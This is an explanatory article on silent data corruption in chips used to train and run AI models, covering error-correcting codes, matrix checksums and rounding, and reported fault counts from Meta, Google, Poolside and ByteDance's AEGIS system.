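# Silent hardware faults and the verification of deployed AI

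## How a chip can compute a wrong answer without reporting it

A silent error is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without reporting an error. Suppose a processor multiplies 12 by 12 and returns 152. The program continues with this plausible number, and the machine's error log stays empty. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). It has become a practical problem for artificial intelligence because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once and then run them for very many people. It also complicates oversight. Proposals for checking how a developer trained or ran a model often involve repeating a computation and comparing the results, which are harder to interpret if some of the hardware computes wrongly.

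### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure. The fault is the physical cause, the error is the wrong value it produces in the machine, and a failure happens when the machine's service to its user goes wrong. In the multiplication above, the fault might be one output wire of the multiplier circuit that is stuck at 1. In binary, 144 is 10010000. The stuck wire turns the fourth digit from the right into a 1, which gives 10011000, or 152. This wrong value is the error, and it causes a failure if it ends up on a customer's invoice.

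The same wire does not affect 12 × 13, because the answer, 156, is 10011100 in binary and already has a 1 in that place. Whether a fault causes an error depends on the numbers that pass through the chip, so a chip can have a fault for a long time without producing an error. This is a large part of why factory tests miss such chips. In a July 2025 post on its engineering blog, Meta says it is impractical to test all possible data values, and adds that these faults also depend on a device's voltage, frequency, temperature and age.

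The Open Compute Project, an industry group that works on shared data-center hardware, calls the outcome of a fault benign if the program's output is unaffected and corrected if the hardware repairs the damage. In a detected unrecoverable error, the hardware detects the problem but cannot restore the right value. A fault can also make a program hang and never finish, or crash, for example because a wrong number sends it to a memory address that does not exist. Detected errors, crashes and hangs delay work, but they alert the operator that something went wrong. In a silent error, the program finishes with a wrong result and the operator has no reason to doubt it.

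In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, simulated faults in a data-center graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. They modeled the chip down to its logic gates, fixed one point at a time to 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. The work took more than three million simulator hours. About 25,000 runs ended in silent errors, and 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hang. The researchers had first removed fault sites that their programs could not reach, so this near-even split applies to the simulation, not to a working cluster.

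The more useful finding is probably the kind of wrong values that appeared. Of some 600 million corrupted values, about half were zero and 48% were other ordinary numbers. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Software often screens for infinities and NaNs because they are easy to spot, but on these figures that screen would miss nearly all the corrupted values.

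Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is a one-off disturbance of a healthy chip, for instance when a particle strikes a circuit and flips a bit. If the operator runs the calculation again, the right answer comes back. A defective chip has a lasting physical flaw and can produce wrong results again and again. Some chips leave the factory with the flaw and others develop it with age. (Usage varies: Meta's post applies "transient" to faults that appear only under certain conditions, such as heavy load, and a lasting flaw can behave in just that way.)

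A defect that repeatedly causes errors may not cause them every time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied defective processors from Alibaba Cloud in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023). On one processor, a particular test gave wrong results only above 59°C, which is well within the normal working range. Several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. Another processor failed one test only if a different test had run just before it and warmed up the chip. An engineer who repeats a suspicious calculation after the machine has cooled may therefore get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the fault was transient.

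### What error-correcting codes protect

Computers have a good defense against flipped bits in memory. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. The simplest version is a single parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The binary form of 144 has two 1s, so the memory stores a parity bit of 0. If a particle later flips one digit, the count becomes odd and no longer matches the parity bit, so the hardware detects the change. With several parity bits that cover overlapping groups of digits, the pattern of mismatches also shows which digit flipped, so the hardware can flip it back. Standard ECC corrects one wrong bit and detects two.

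This works because memory only has to give back the same bits that went in. A multiplier produces new bits, and there is no earlier copy of the answer to compare them with. ECC doesn't help afterwards either. When the faulty multiplier sends 152 to memory, the memory hardware counts three 1s in the binary number and stores a parity bit of 1. The parity bit matches the wrong number, so the check passes every time a program reads it. Wang and colleagues point out that, in processors generally, a result that is wrong before the hardware computes its parity will still pass the parity check.

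The same gap exists in tensor cores, the GPU circuits that do most of the computation for AI. They multiply grids of numbers (matrices) by adding up long series of products. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) reports that the registers holding these running sums for integer arithmetic have neither parity nor ECC. If a particle strike flips a bit of the sum, the chip writes the wrong total through ECC-protected caches into ECC-protected memory without reporting an error.

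Arithmetic can be checked, but doing so takes much more than a few extra bits. Running everything twice and comparing the results doubles the work, and if the results differ, a third run is needed to identify the wrong one by majority. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a paper about computing on encrypted data, also lists guardbands (safety margins in how a chip operates), but finds that the hardware defenses together still do not eliminate silent errors. Wang and colleagues consider the overhead of full duplication too high for most applications, given how few processors are defective.

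Freivalds' algorithm can check a matrix multiplication with much less computation than repeating it. To test whether A × B equals C, the checker picks a random list of numbers x, computes B × x, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with C × x. A wrong C will very probably fail the comparison. Napolean and colleagues built a version for integer arithmetic on NVIDIA's H100 GPU that misses a wrong product with a probability of at most 1 in 2<sup>141</sup>. It added 49% to the running time for matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, and 11% for matrices four times as wide, mainly because the GPU has to fetch all the numbers from memory a second time. That slowdown is acceptable for some uses, but it is much larger than the barely noticeable overhead of error protection in memory.

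### The discovery in ordinary processors

The current discussion of silent hardware faults began with ordinary processors (CPUs), which run general software, rather than with AI chips. That early work supplied the vocabulary and the first real count of such faults.

Most software relies on the assumption that a processor either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reports that a few cores (the separate computing units inside a processor) in Google's large fleet of servers kept running but occasionally made mistakes that manufacturing tests had not caught. The paper calls such cores "mercurial". A small change in the code could greatly affect how reliably they worked. In one case retold by Wang and colleagues, some processors returned wrong results for rarely used instructions, and a large data-analysis program gave wrong answers.

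Meta's paper *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* appeared in the same year. In its best-known case, a machine sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files. Tracing a fault like this to one processor can take months of engineering work because the visible symptom is missing data somewhere else.

Neither Google nor Meta published an exact rate. Google reported a few bad cores per several thousand machines, and Meta reported hundreds of bad processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. Wang and colleagues tested more than one million processors in 28 Alibaba Cloud data centers over 32 months and found 361 defective ones per million. Tests before the machines entered service caught about 326 of these, and regular tests during service caught the other 35, some of which had already passed several rounds. Rates for different processor designs ranged from 8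 to 929 per million, and newer designs were no better than older ones.

The manufacturer confirmed every defect in the count, but the true rate may be higher because the researchers also found faulty processors that their 633 test programs could not detect.

In one of Alibaba's cases, the fault affected the check itself. A storage application kept reporting that customers' data did not match its checksum, a short number that software computes from a larger piece of data to detect later changes. After weeks of debugging, engineers found a processor that intermittently miscalculated the checksum. Such a fault can cause a mismatch even when the data is intact. Anyone who uses checksums to verify someone else's computation could run into the same problem.

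### Training, text generation and rounding

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. In the basic arrangement, each chip takes a different batch of text and predicts what comes next. It then calculates, for every weight, how a small change would affect the prediction error. This list of values is the gradient. The chips exchange their gradients, average them, and all apply the same averaged change before starting the next round. (The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers also split each copy of the model across several.)

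Averaging spreads one chip's mistake to all the others. Suppose four chips compute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for some weight, for an average of 0.2. If the last chip wrongly returns 8.2, the average becomes 2.2, and all four chips, including the three healthy ones, change the weight by eleven times the correct amount. Averaging over thousands of chips dilutes a modest mistake but not a NaN, because any average that includes a NaN is itself NaN. Meta describes NaNs spreading in this way until the whole cluster halts. A wrong number that looks plausible can be harder to deal with. Meta reports that training then appears to progress without any real improvement, and that the damage may take weeks or months to show.

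A deployed model's weights no longer change. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. If a hardware error changes one token, every later step starts from different text, and the rest of the answer may differ.

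A difference between two runs of the same computation doesn't always reveal a fault, because healthy chips round and can therefore produce different results. Imagine a calculator that keeps four significant digits. It computes 1000 + 0.4 as 1000, since 1000.4 does not fit, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. But if it first adds 0.4 + 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 1000, it rounds the sum of 1000.8 to 1001. The calculator worked correctly both times, but the order of the additions changed the answer.

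GPUs keep more digits, in binary, but the same thing happens. A GPU divides a long sum among many units and combines their partial results. The order of addition can change with the number of chips, the software version, or how many users' requests the machine is handling together. The resulting differences, known as numerical noise, are usually tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two have almost equal scores.

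Real hardware errors can also be small. On the defective processors that Wang and colleagues examined, 99.9% of the wrong results in double precision (64-bit numbers with a fractional part) were off by less than 0.02%. A small discrepancy therefore does not prove a fault, since it might come from rounding. Integer arithmetic avoids this ambiguity because whole numbers need no rounding, so their sum is the same in any order. This allowed Napolean and colleagues to make their check exact. But models generally convert the integers back into rounded numbers between steps, which reintroduces rounding differences.

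### The arithmetic of scale

Figures for AI chips are rougher than Alibaba's count. In its post, Meta puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices and attributes this to the increased density of circuits in AI accelerators. Meta says engineers had reduced older kinds of bit flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays, to one fault per million devices. Dimitris Gizopoulos, a professor of computer architecture at the University of Athens, cautions on the blog Computer Architecture Today that "one in a thousand" is the share of chips with a defect that can cause silent errors, not the rate at which those errors happen. Gizopoulos considers that rate very hard to estimate.

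If one chip in 1,000 is defective, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain 16 defective ones on average. If the defects were independent, the chance of such a cluster having none would be about one in nine million. At Alibaba's overall rate for ordinary processors, the expected number is about six. Testing before use could reduce the number a great deal. If the only defective processors left were those that its early tests missed, there would be roughly one for every two such clusters.

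These figures count defective chips, not the errors they make. On Alibaba's defective processors, error rates in test programs ranged from one wrong result in 100 minutes to hundreds per minute. A defective chip produces no errors as long as its work doesn't use the flawed circuit.

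## Silent errors counted in Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini training runs

Defective chips in a running training cluster are hard to count. Engineers can more easily count the times a silent error disrupted training enough for them to notice and find the cause. Meta published such a count for Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models, and Google has given figures for two generations of its Gemini models.

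### Six interruptions in 54 days

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The GPUs worked in step, so one failed GPU could stop the whole job and force a restart from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of this training. Meta had planned 47 of them, for instance to upgrade firmware. It attributed six of the 419 unplanned interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption.

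A cluster of 16,384 GPUs accumulates about 21.2 million GPU-hours in 54 days, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Six silent errors in that time is a rate of one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The cluster accumulated that many hours every nine days, which would take a single GPU about 400 years.

Six events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such errors occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 9.6 million GPU-hours to one per 1.6 million. Meta also lists silent corruption as a suspected hardware problem, not a confirmed one. The count includes only errors that interrupted the job. Meta found the training very stable, with few sudden jumps in the prediction error, but a miscalculation too small to cause a jump could have gone unnoticed.

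So the count doesn't conflict with Meta's later estimate of one silent fault per thousand devices, or about 16 in this cluster. Engineers may have removed some of the defective chips before the run, and others may have made only errors that nobody noticed.

The rate also depends on whether one counts interruptions or machines. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of its 678 unexpected interruptions, 37 (5.5%) fall under "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption", a broader category that includes NaN errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, so a faulty server stopped the job about five times on average.

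The paper also gives a figure of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which allows a rough estimate of the rate. If each server had eight GPUs, a common arrangement, the job would have taken about 74 days to reach 678 interruptions and used some 57 million GPU-hours. That is one numerical interruption per 1.5 million GPU-hours and one faulty server per 8 million. The true intervals may be shorter, because Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, almost three times as often as this calculation implies. At that higher rate, there would be one numerical interruption per 550,000 GPU-hours and one faulty server per 3 million.

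Silent errors would have made up a larger share of interruptions in the second job even if their own rate had stayed the same, because Meta reduced other kinds of failure between the two jobs. Faulty GPU computation, for example, fell from the leading cause of interruptions to fourth place. The two percentages therefore don't show that silent errors became four times as common.

These 37 interruptions were also unusually hard to explain. Meta's automatic systems handled many other failures, but people often had to investigate the numerical ones, and finding a cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

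Meta has since built a test that trains a model on one server at a time, always with the same data. The test turns off software optimizations that could make results vary between runs, so healthy servers should produce identical checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect.

### How Google repeats a suspicious step

*Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini models, says that Google expected silent errors to affect training "every week or two" at the scale of its largest run, but it doesn't give a count. The nine-day interval in the Llama 3 run falls within that range. The comparison is loose, however, because Google trained the model on "a large fleet" of TPUs, its own AI chips, across several data centers, and a rate per chip can't be calculated without the number of chips.

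An early version of the Gemini report named cosmic rays as one cause of machine failures. Google later removed the remark, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. A chip hit by a particle still works properly and doesn't need replacing, but the measures Google describes are mostly aimed at lasting defects. Google tested idle machines for silent errors, kept spare hardware ready, and repeated computations to find the machines that had produced errors.

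Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster version of this last method. Google trained these models on several groups of 8,960 TPUs. In earlier large runs, it could take many hours to find a machine with silent errors. Training stopped during the search, and afterwards the system had to go back and repeat a large number of steps that might have been corrupted. (A step is one round of training.)

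In the new method, a program that controls the whole job monitors its metrics. Google doesn't list them, but natural candidates are the prediction error and the overall size of the gradient. If a value looks suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step with the same weights and text. The computation is deterministic, so healthy chips should produce exactly the same bits again. If it weren't deterministic, numerical noise could make two correct runs differ, and the comparison would be much less useful.

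Suppose the prediction error suddenly doubles. If repeating the step gives exactly the same value, the cause is probably an unusual batch of text or a problem with the model itself. If the value differs, a chip probably miscalculated in one of the two runs.

The system then has to find that chip among thousands. Each chip computes checksums of its intermediate results, and the system compares them between the two runs. If four chips pass their results along a chain and the third computed a wrong result in the first run, only the checksums of the third and fourth chips will differ between runs. The fourth chip's differ only because it received wrong numbers from the third, so the earliest mismatch points to the faulty chip. Google says the system identifies such chips within a few minutes and quickly excludes them from the job.

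During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because it suspected silent errors, and it found hardware corruption in 6% of those cases. Out of every 10,000 steps, it repeated about 25 and found corruption in about 1.5. There were about 16 unconfirmed alarms for every confirmed one.

Google could react to weak signs of trouble because each alarm added roughly one step to training rather than stopping it for hours. Most suspicious steps were not caused by faulty hardware, so odd training metrics are weak evidence of a hardware fault.

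It's difficult to say how often these errors occurred in calendar time without knowing how long a step takes. Salpekar and colleagues mention steps of about 20 seconds on Meta's largest cluster. If Google's steps took as long, its system would have found a corrupted step about every day and a half. This is more frequent than the "week or two" of the first report, but it wouldn't show that the chips had become less reliable. The new system may find more errors, the number of chips may have changed, and one faulty chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it.

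### Errors that don't look suspicious

The figure of 1.5 corrupted steps per 10,000 is a lower bound because Google repeated only the steps that looked suspicious. The true rate is the rate of detected corruption divided by the share of corrupted steps that look suspicious. It would be 3 per 10,000 if half of them do, and 150 per 10,000 if only one in a hundred does. Google's figures don't show which is closer.

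Poolside, a company that builds AI models for programming, had a faulty machine that went unnoticed in this way. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the machine was found silently miscalculating during a training run in which the overall size of the gradient had jumped to about a million. The same machine had taken part in earlier runs, where it caused only subtle symptoms. Poolside attributes the difference to the smaller numbers inside the model during those earlier runs.

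Poolside also uses a check that does not depend on suspicious metrics. It trains several copies of a model in parallel, and because every copy applies the same averaged gradient, their weights should remain bit-for-bit identical. The system regularly hashes each copy's weights and compares the results. If a chip applies an update incorrectly, its copy no longer matches the others.

However, the check misses gradient errors that a chip makes before the averaging, because all the copies then make the same wrong change to their weights and the hashes still agree. A mismatch doesn't prove that a chip is defective, since Poolside's checks also exposed software bugs, including one that gave some numbers a different precision in one copy of the model.

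A company could estimate its hidden errors by repeating randomly chosen training steps. Meta describes a version in which a separate set of machines repeats the steps. If the results differ, training stops, and engineers investigate only the machines involved while the rest of the job continues on new ones. Using different machines can also expose a defective chip that makes the same mistake twice, which would pass a repeat on the same hardware. But Meta says the approach requires major changes to the training software, more data transfer and extra hardware, and gives no error rate from using it.

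A useful estimate would also require many repeats. If a company repeated 1,000 random steps and found no differences, it could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 30 steps in 10,000 contained an error that such a repeat would reveal. That limit is twenty times the rate Google detected, 1.5 per 10,000. To lower the limit to Google's rate, the company would have to repeat about 20,000 steps and find no differences.

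Another option is to test the chips themselves. Meta's Fleetscanner tool runs tests during maintenance and covers all of Meta's servers every 45 to 60 days, about as long as the period covered by the Llama 3 count. A chip that became defective just after its test could therefore stay in use for weeks. Another tool, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the servers within days, though it too can miss faults that depend on the data.

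### Faults that raise an alarm

Most hardware problems in these clusters are not silent. The simplest kind, according to Meta, is a device that fails to power on, which a basic health check can find. Other faults come and go as conditions change, but the machine still logs them. Meta's 2025 post attributes more than 66% of training interruptions to hardware failures in components such as memory and network switches. In the Llama 3 count, confirmed and suspected hardware problems account for about 78%.

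The most detailed public figures on logged GPU errors come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,056 GPUs. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 11.7 million GPU-hours of Delta's error logs. About 2.1 million of those hours came from H100s and the rest from A100s, the previous generation of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs.

Cui and colleagues counted the memory errors that ECC could detect but not repair. They found one per 88,768 GPU-hours on the H100s and one per 283,271 on the A100s. The H100s' error rate was 3.2 times as high, though the difference is much smaller per gigabyte. They think the main reason for the higher rate is that the H100s have 2.4 times as much memory.

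The table compares these rates with those from the Llama 3 run. The Llama 3 figures for GPU-hours per event are the total of 21.2 million GPU-hours divided by Meta's event counts.

| System | Event | Count | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | Any unexpected interruption | 419 | 51,000 |
| Llama 3 run | Interruption due to a faulty GPU | 148 | 143,000 |
| Llama 3 run | Interruption due to GPU main memory | 72 | 295,000 |
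| Llama 3 run | Interruption due to silent data corruption | 6 | 3,500,000 |
| Delta, H100 | Memory error that ECC could not repair | 24 | 89,000 |
| Delta, A100 | Memory error that ECC could not repair | 34 | 283,000 |

(Meta's paper gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of unexpected interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.)

In the Llama 3 run, problems with the GPUs' main memory stopped training twelve times as often as silent errors did. The memory error rate on Delta's H100s is about 40 times the silent error rate in the Llama 3 run. This comparison is less reliable because it uses data from two different systems. Cui and colleagues counted errors in logs, whereas Meta counted interruptions and assigned a cause to each. Delta's H100s also share a package with an ordinary processor, and their error rate is based on only 24 errors.

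Cui and colleagues also logged many other errors that are weaker evidence of hardware faults. Of the 16,642 critical errors on Delta, 10,600 involved the unit that manages access to memory, and mistakes in users' programs can also cause such errors. Some faults depended heavily on the generation of GPU. A small control processor on the chip failed 3,857 times on the A100s but only three times on the H100s. The ratio of silent to visible errors can therefore change greatly between generations, even if silent errors stay equally frequent.

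A visible error can be disruptive. On Delta, a program had been running on an H100 for almost 23 hours when two bits flipped in the GPU's memory. ECC detected the error but could not repair it, and the program ended eleven seconds later. The server was out of service for about 19 hours. But the user knew the run had failed and could restart it.

Delta's logs can't show how often silent errors occurred. At the Llama 3 rate, Delta would have had about three silent errors serious enough to interrupt a large training job over its 11.7 million GPU-hours. Users would have had little chance of noticing them, because about 74% of jobs ran on a single GPU and there was usually no second copy of the computation to compare with.

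Newer figures from the chip makers also concern visible faults. A full system of Google's seventh-generation TPUs has 9,216 chips in 144 groups of 64. In *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, Vasudev and Pichika (2026) state that at least 130 of these groups are fully working for 95% of the month. Google counts a whole group as unhealthy if one chip or connection fails, but a chip that silently miscalculates could still count as working. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) of NVIDIA offer the rule of thumb that a failure rate of 0.01% means daily failures in a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, but they don't give a separate rate for silent errors.

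NVIDIA describes the effect of silent errors on the training and use of large language models as "poorly understood" in a talk summary on the website of @Scale, an engineering conference series. Google does not appear to have published comparable figures for any Gemini model after 2.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not seem to have published a silent error rate. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has reported on silent errors over 35 million GPU-hours of training.

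## What ByteDance found by checking training for 35 million GPU-hours

ByteDance checked its training calculations for errors, whereas Google waited for its training metrics to look odd. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University built into ByteDance's training jobs, some of which ran on around 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS tests whether the result of a matrix multiplication is consistent with its inputs, and it compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice.

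### Checking a matrix product by its row sums

Huang and Abraham (1984) proposed the matrix test for computers with many processors in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*. They mention that people had already used such sums to check desk calculations.

Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C. C's row sums must equal A times B's row sums. In symbols, if **1** is a column of ones, then (AB)**1** = A(B**1**). The right side gives the same numbers as the left without using C.

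For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). B's rows sum to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. C's rows also sum to 41 and 93, so the check passes.

Suppose a faulty circuit returns 58 instead of 50. C's bottom row then adds up to 101 instead of 93, so this row contains an error of 8. The same test on columns locates the wrong entry. A's columns add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by B gives 62 and 72, but C's columns add up to 62 and 80. The wrong entry must be in the right-hand column of the bottom row, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

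For large matrices, the check takes far less compute than the multiplication itself. If A and B each have 4,096 rows and columns, computing C takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking its row sums takes about 17 million multiplications and 50 million additions.

But errors can cancel out. If the chip had also returned 35 instead of 43, the bottom row would still add up to 93. Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies by random numbers instead of ones, makes such cancellation very unlikely.

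AEGIS uses a related shortcut to check attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Attention computes weighted averages, with weights that add up to 1. When training passes a gradient back through an average, the gradient is split according to the same weights. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 split a gradient of 10 into 7 and 3. The total should be the same before and after the split, so AEGIS only has to compare the two totals. They also differ if an earlier mistake made the weights add up to something other than 1.

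### How rounding hides an error

Rounding can make the two routes give slightly different sums even on a healthy chip. Huang and Abraham therefore allowed a small tolerance, but warned that rounding could still cause false alarms.

AI training makes this harder because it mostly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. In a row of 4,096 entries of about this size, some positive and some negative, rounding changes each entry by up to 1, and these changes typically add up to a discrepancy of about 37. An error of 8 in one entry would be too small to distinguish from this rounding.

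Engineers often calculate the tolerance with a formula that holds only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but about 32 with bfloat16, according to *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026). The formula therefore gives no usable tolerance for bfloat16 sums of this length.

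Khosla instead measured the discrepancies on a healthy GPU and chose a tolerance that should cause about one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the finished products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, but none of the 600 cases with flips in the last three bits, which changed a number by about 0.4% to 3%.

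AEGIS avoids much of this problem by adding up the rows for its checksum while the values are still in 32 bits. A GPU's matrix circuits take in bfloat16 numbers but keep their running sums in 32 bits, and they round to bfloat16 only when they write out the result. In the example above, the rounding discrepancy would shrink from about 37 to a small fraction of 1, so the error of 8 would stand out clearly.

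Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) estimate in *V-ABFT* that checking before the final rounding lets the test detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. Lei and colleagues found an even larger difference when they added artificial errors during training. The 32-bit check caught nearly all errors as large as its own typical rounding discrepancy. A check on the rounded results matched that rate only when errors were about 10,000 times as large, and it located no faults in production.

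AEGIS still needs a tolerance, which it adjusts during training. It raises the tolerance after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and gradually lowers it if no more alarms follow. This works because the rounding discrepancy depends on the size of the numbers inside the model, which changes slowly.

### Comparing work that training does twice

Training first runs text forward through the model to get a prediction, then works backward to calculate the gradient. The backward pass needs many intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all would take too much memory, so engineers commonly discard some and recompute them when needed. As with Google's repeated steps, deterministic software should produce the same bits both times, so rounding doesn't interfere with comparing the two results.

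AEGIS reduces each of the two results to a short fingerprint, because storing them in full would defeat the purpose of discarding them. The fingerprint records, for each binary digit position, whether the number of 1s across all the numbers in the result is odd or even. This is the parity bit from memory protection, applied to a large set of numbers. If the fingerprints differ, at least one result is wrong. AEGIS only needs a fingerprint of the last result in a chain of operations, because an earlier mistake normally changes everything after it.

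A parity fingerprint misses an error if the same digit flips in two numbers, since the count of 1s stays even or odd as before. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a later system on small models. That system adds a second fingerprint that also depends on each number's position, so two changes are less likely to cancel.

Rounding can cause a checksum mismatch, so it is weaker evidence of a fault than a fingerprint mismatch. AEGIS therefore repeats the suspicious calculation and compares the results bit by bit before reporting a fault. It usually saves only the row with the largest discrepancy and the inputs needed to recompute that row.

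If a GPU confirmed a suspected error immediately, thousands of others working in step with it might have to wait. But GPUs in large training jobs are regularly idle anyway, because engineers place different layers of the model on different GPUs, and each GPU has to wait for numbers from its neighbors. AEGIS does most of its confirmation work in these gaps and sets aside a little time at the end of each step for the rest. Once it confirms an error, engineers can remove the GPU and restart training from the previous checkpoint.

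A chip that makes exactly the same mistake twice would still pass the check, but Lei and colleagues saw no incident that recurred every time. On one faulty GPU, for example, they trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run diverged. This is only partly reassuring, because a method that looks for differences between runs will mostly find irregular faults.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses the recomputation as a check, combining it with idle GPU time to run every operation of training twice. Its tests used up to 32 GPUs. AEGIS checks less of the computation, but ByteDance has used it at a far larger scale.

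### Eighteen incidents, fifteen of them invisible

During 35 million GPU-hours of training, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. It found 12 by comparing repeated results and the other six by using the checksums and a statistical warning based on them. Only three incidents caused a visible failure in training, such as a prediction error that turned into a NaN.

The table converts these counts into rates. The last column applies them to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which accumulates 240,000 GPU-hours a day.

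| What ByteDance counted | Number | GPU-hours per event | Days between events on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 |
| Faulty GPUs | 13 | 2.7 million | 11 |
| Incidents with a visible training failure | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 |

ByteDance's overall rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours is almost twice the rate in the Llama 3 run, one per 3.5 million. But Meta counted only errors that interrupted training, so it is fairer to compare its rate with that of ByteDance's three visible failures, which was less than a third as high. With so few events, the difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for ByteDance's visible failures runs from one per 57 million GPU-hours to one per 4 million, which overlaps with the interval for Llama 3.

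The ratio of hidden to visible incidents, five to one, is more informative. If the same ratio had applied to the Llama 3 run, its six interruptions would have come with about 30 silent errors that nobody noticed. That is a rough guess, since it rests on three visible failures at another company. AEGIS may also have caught some faults before they caused visible trouble, in which case the ratio would be lower without it.

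Lei and colleagues don't measure how each hidden incident affected the finished model, so any of them could have been harmless or harmful. They show one incident, in a job on around 10,000 GPUs, in which the prediction error and the size of the gradient both jumped, but most incidents had no such clear symptoms.

AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. If that slowdown applied throughout, the checks used about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 for each incident they detected. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses 17,000 GPU-hours in less than two hours. Training for a week on corrupted weights and then restarting from an older checkpoint would waste far more GPU time.

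ByteDance kept the overhead this low by applying the checksums to only a random sample of operations. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, checking the row sums every time slowed training by about 1.6% on average. Adding column sums, which AEGIS needs to cover all the matrix multiplications in training, raised the slowdown to about 2.4%.

### Faults that came and went

Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. They ran a training job ten times on each machine, and AEGIS detected all eight. The chip vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two.

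This comparison probably favors AEGIS. All eight machines had passed offline stress tests before ByteDance put them into service, so the faults that such tests find easily were already gone. Lei and colleagues mention that the vendor's tests found about 70% of faulty machines in an earlier ByteDance study. AEGIS also seems likely to have discovered some of the eight machines itself, which would make its perfect score less surprising. Still, the test shows that a machine can pass hours of diagnostics and miscalculate during training. No single AEGIS check detected all eight machines, so the system needed several.

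On one of these machines, the wrong entries in a matrix product formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four neighbors. The researchers traced them to a single execution unit, number 94. That unit's matrix circuit got the multiplication wrong, while its ordinary arithmetic circuits gave the right answer for the same inputs.

A clean test result can be misleading. The diagnostic tool had reported a memory fault on another GPU, but after a reboot that GPU passed every offline test. A month later the silent errors came back. AEGIS detected them, and the diagnostic tool reported the same memory fault.

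A different memory fault got past the error-correcting code (ECC). A GPU stored a 32-bit number during the forward pass, and when it read the number back during the backward pass, one bit had changed from 0 to 1. ECC should correct such an error, but it did not react. AEGIS detected the error because the recomputed result no longer matched the original. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC mechanism failed. The bit could also have flipped before the hardware computed the check bits. Such cases may be rare, since *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate ByteDance study of defective GPUs, rules out ECC-protected memory as a source of the errors it examined.

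Every incident that AEGIS detected could be reproduced on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes only after days. This points to defective chips rather than particle strikes on healthy ones. But the evidence is a little one-sided, because ByteDance's chart of incidents includes statistical warnings only for GPUs that AEGIS flagged repeatedly and engineers later confirmed as faulty. That criterion excludes warnings caused by a single particle strike.

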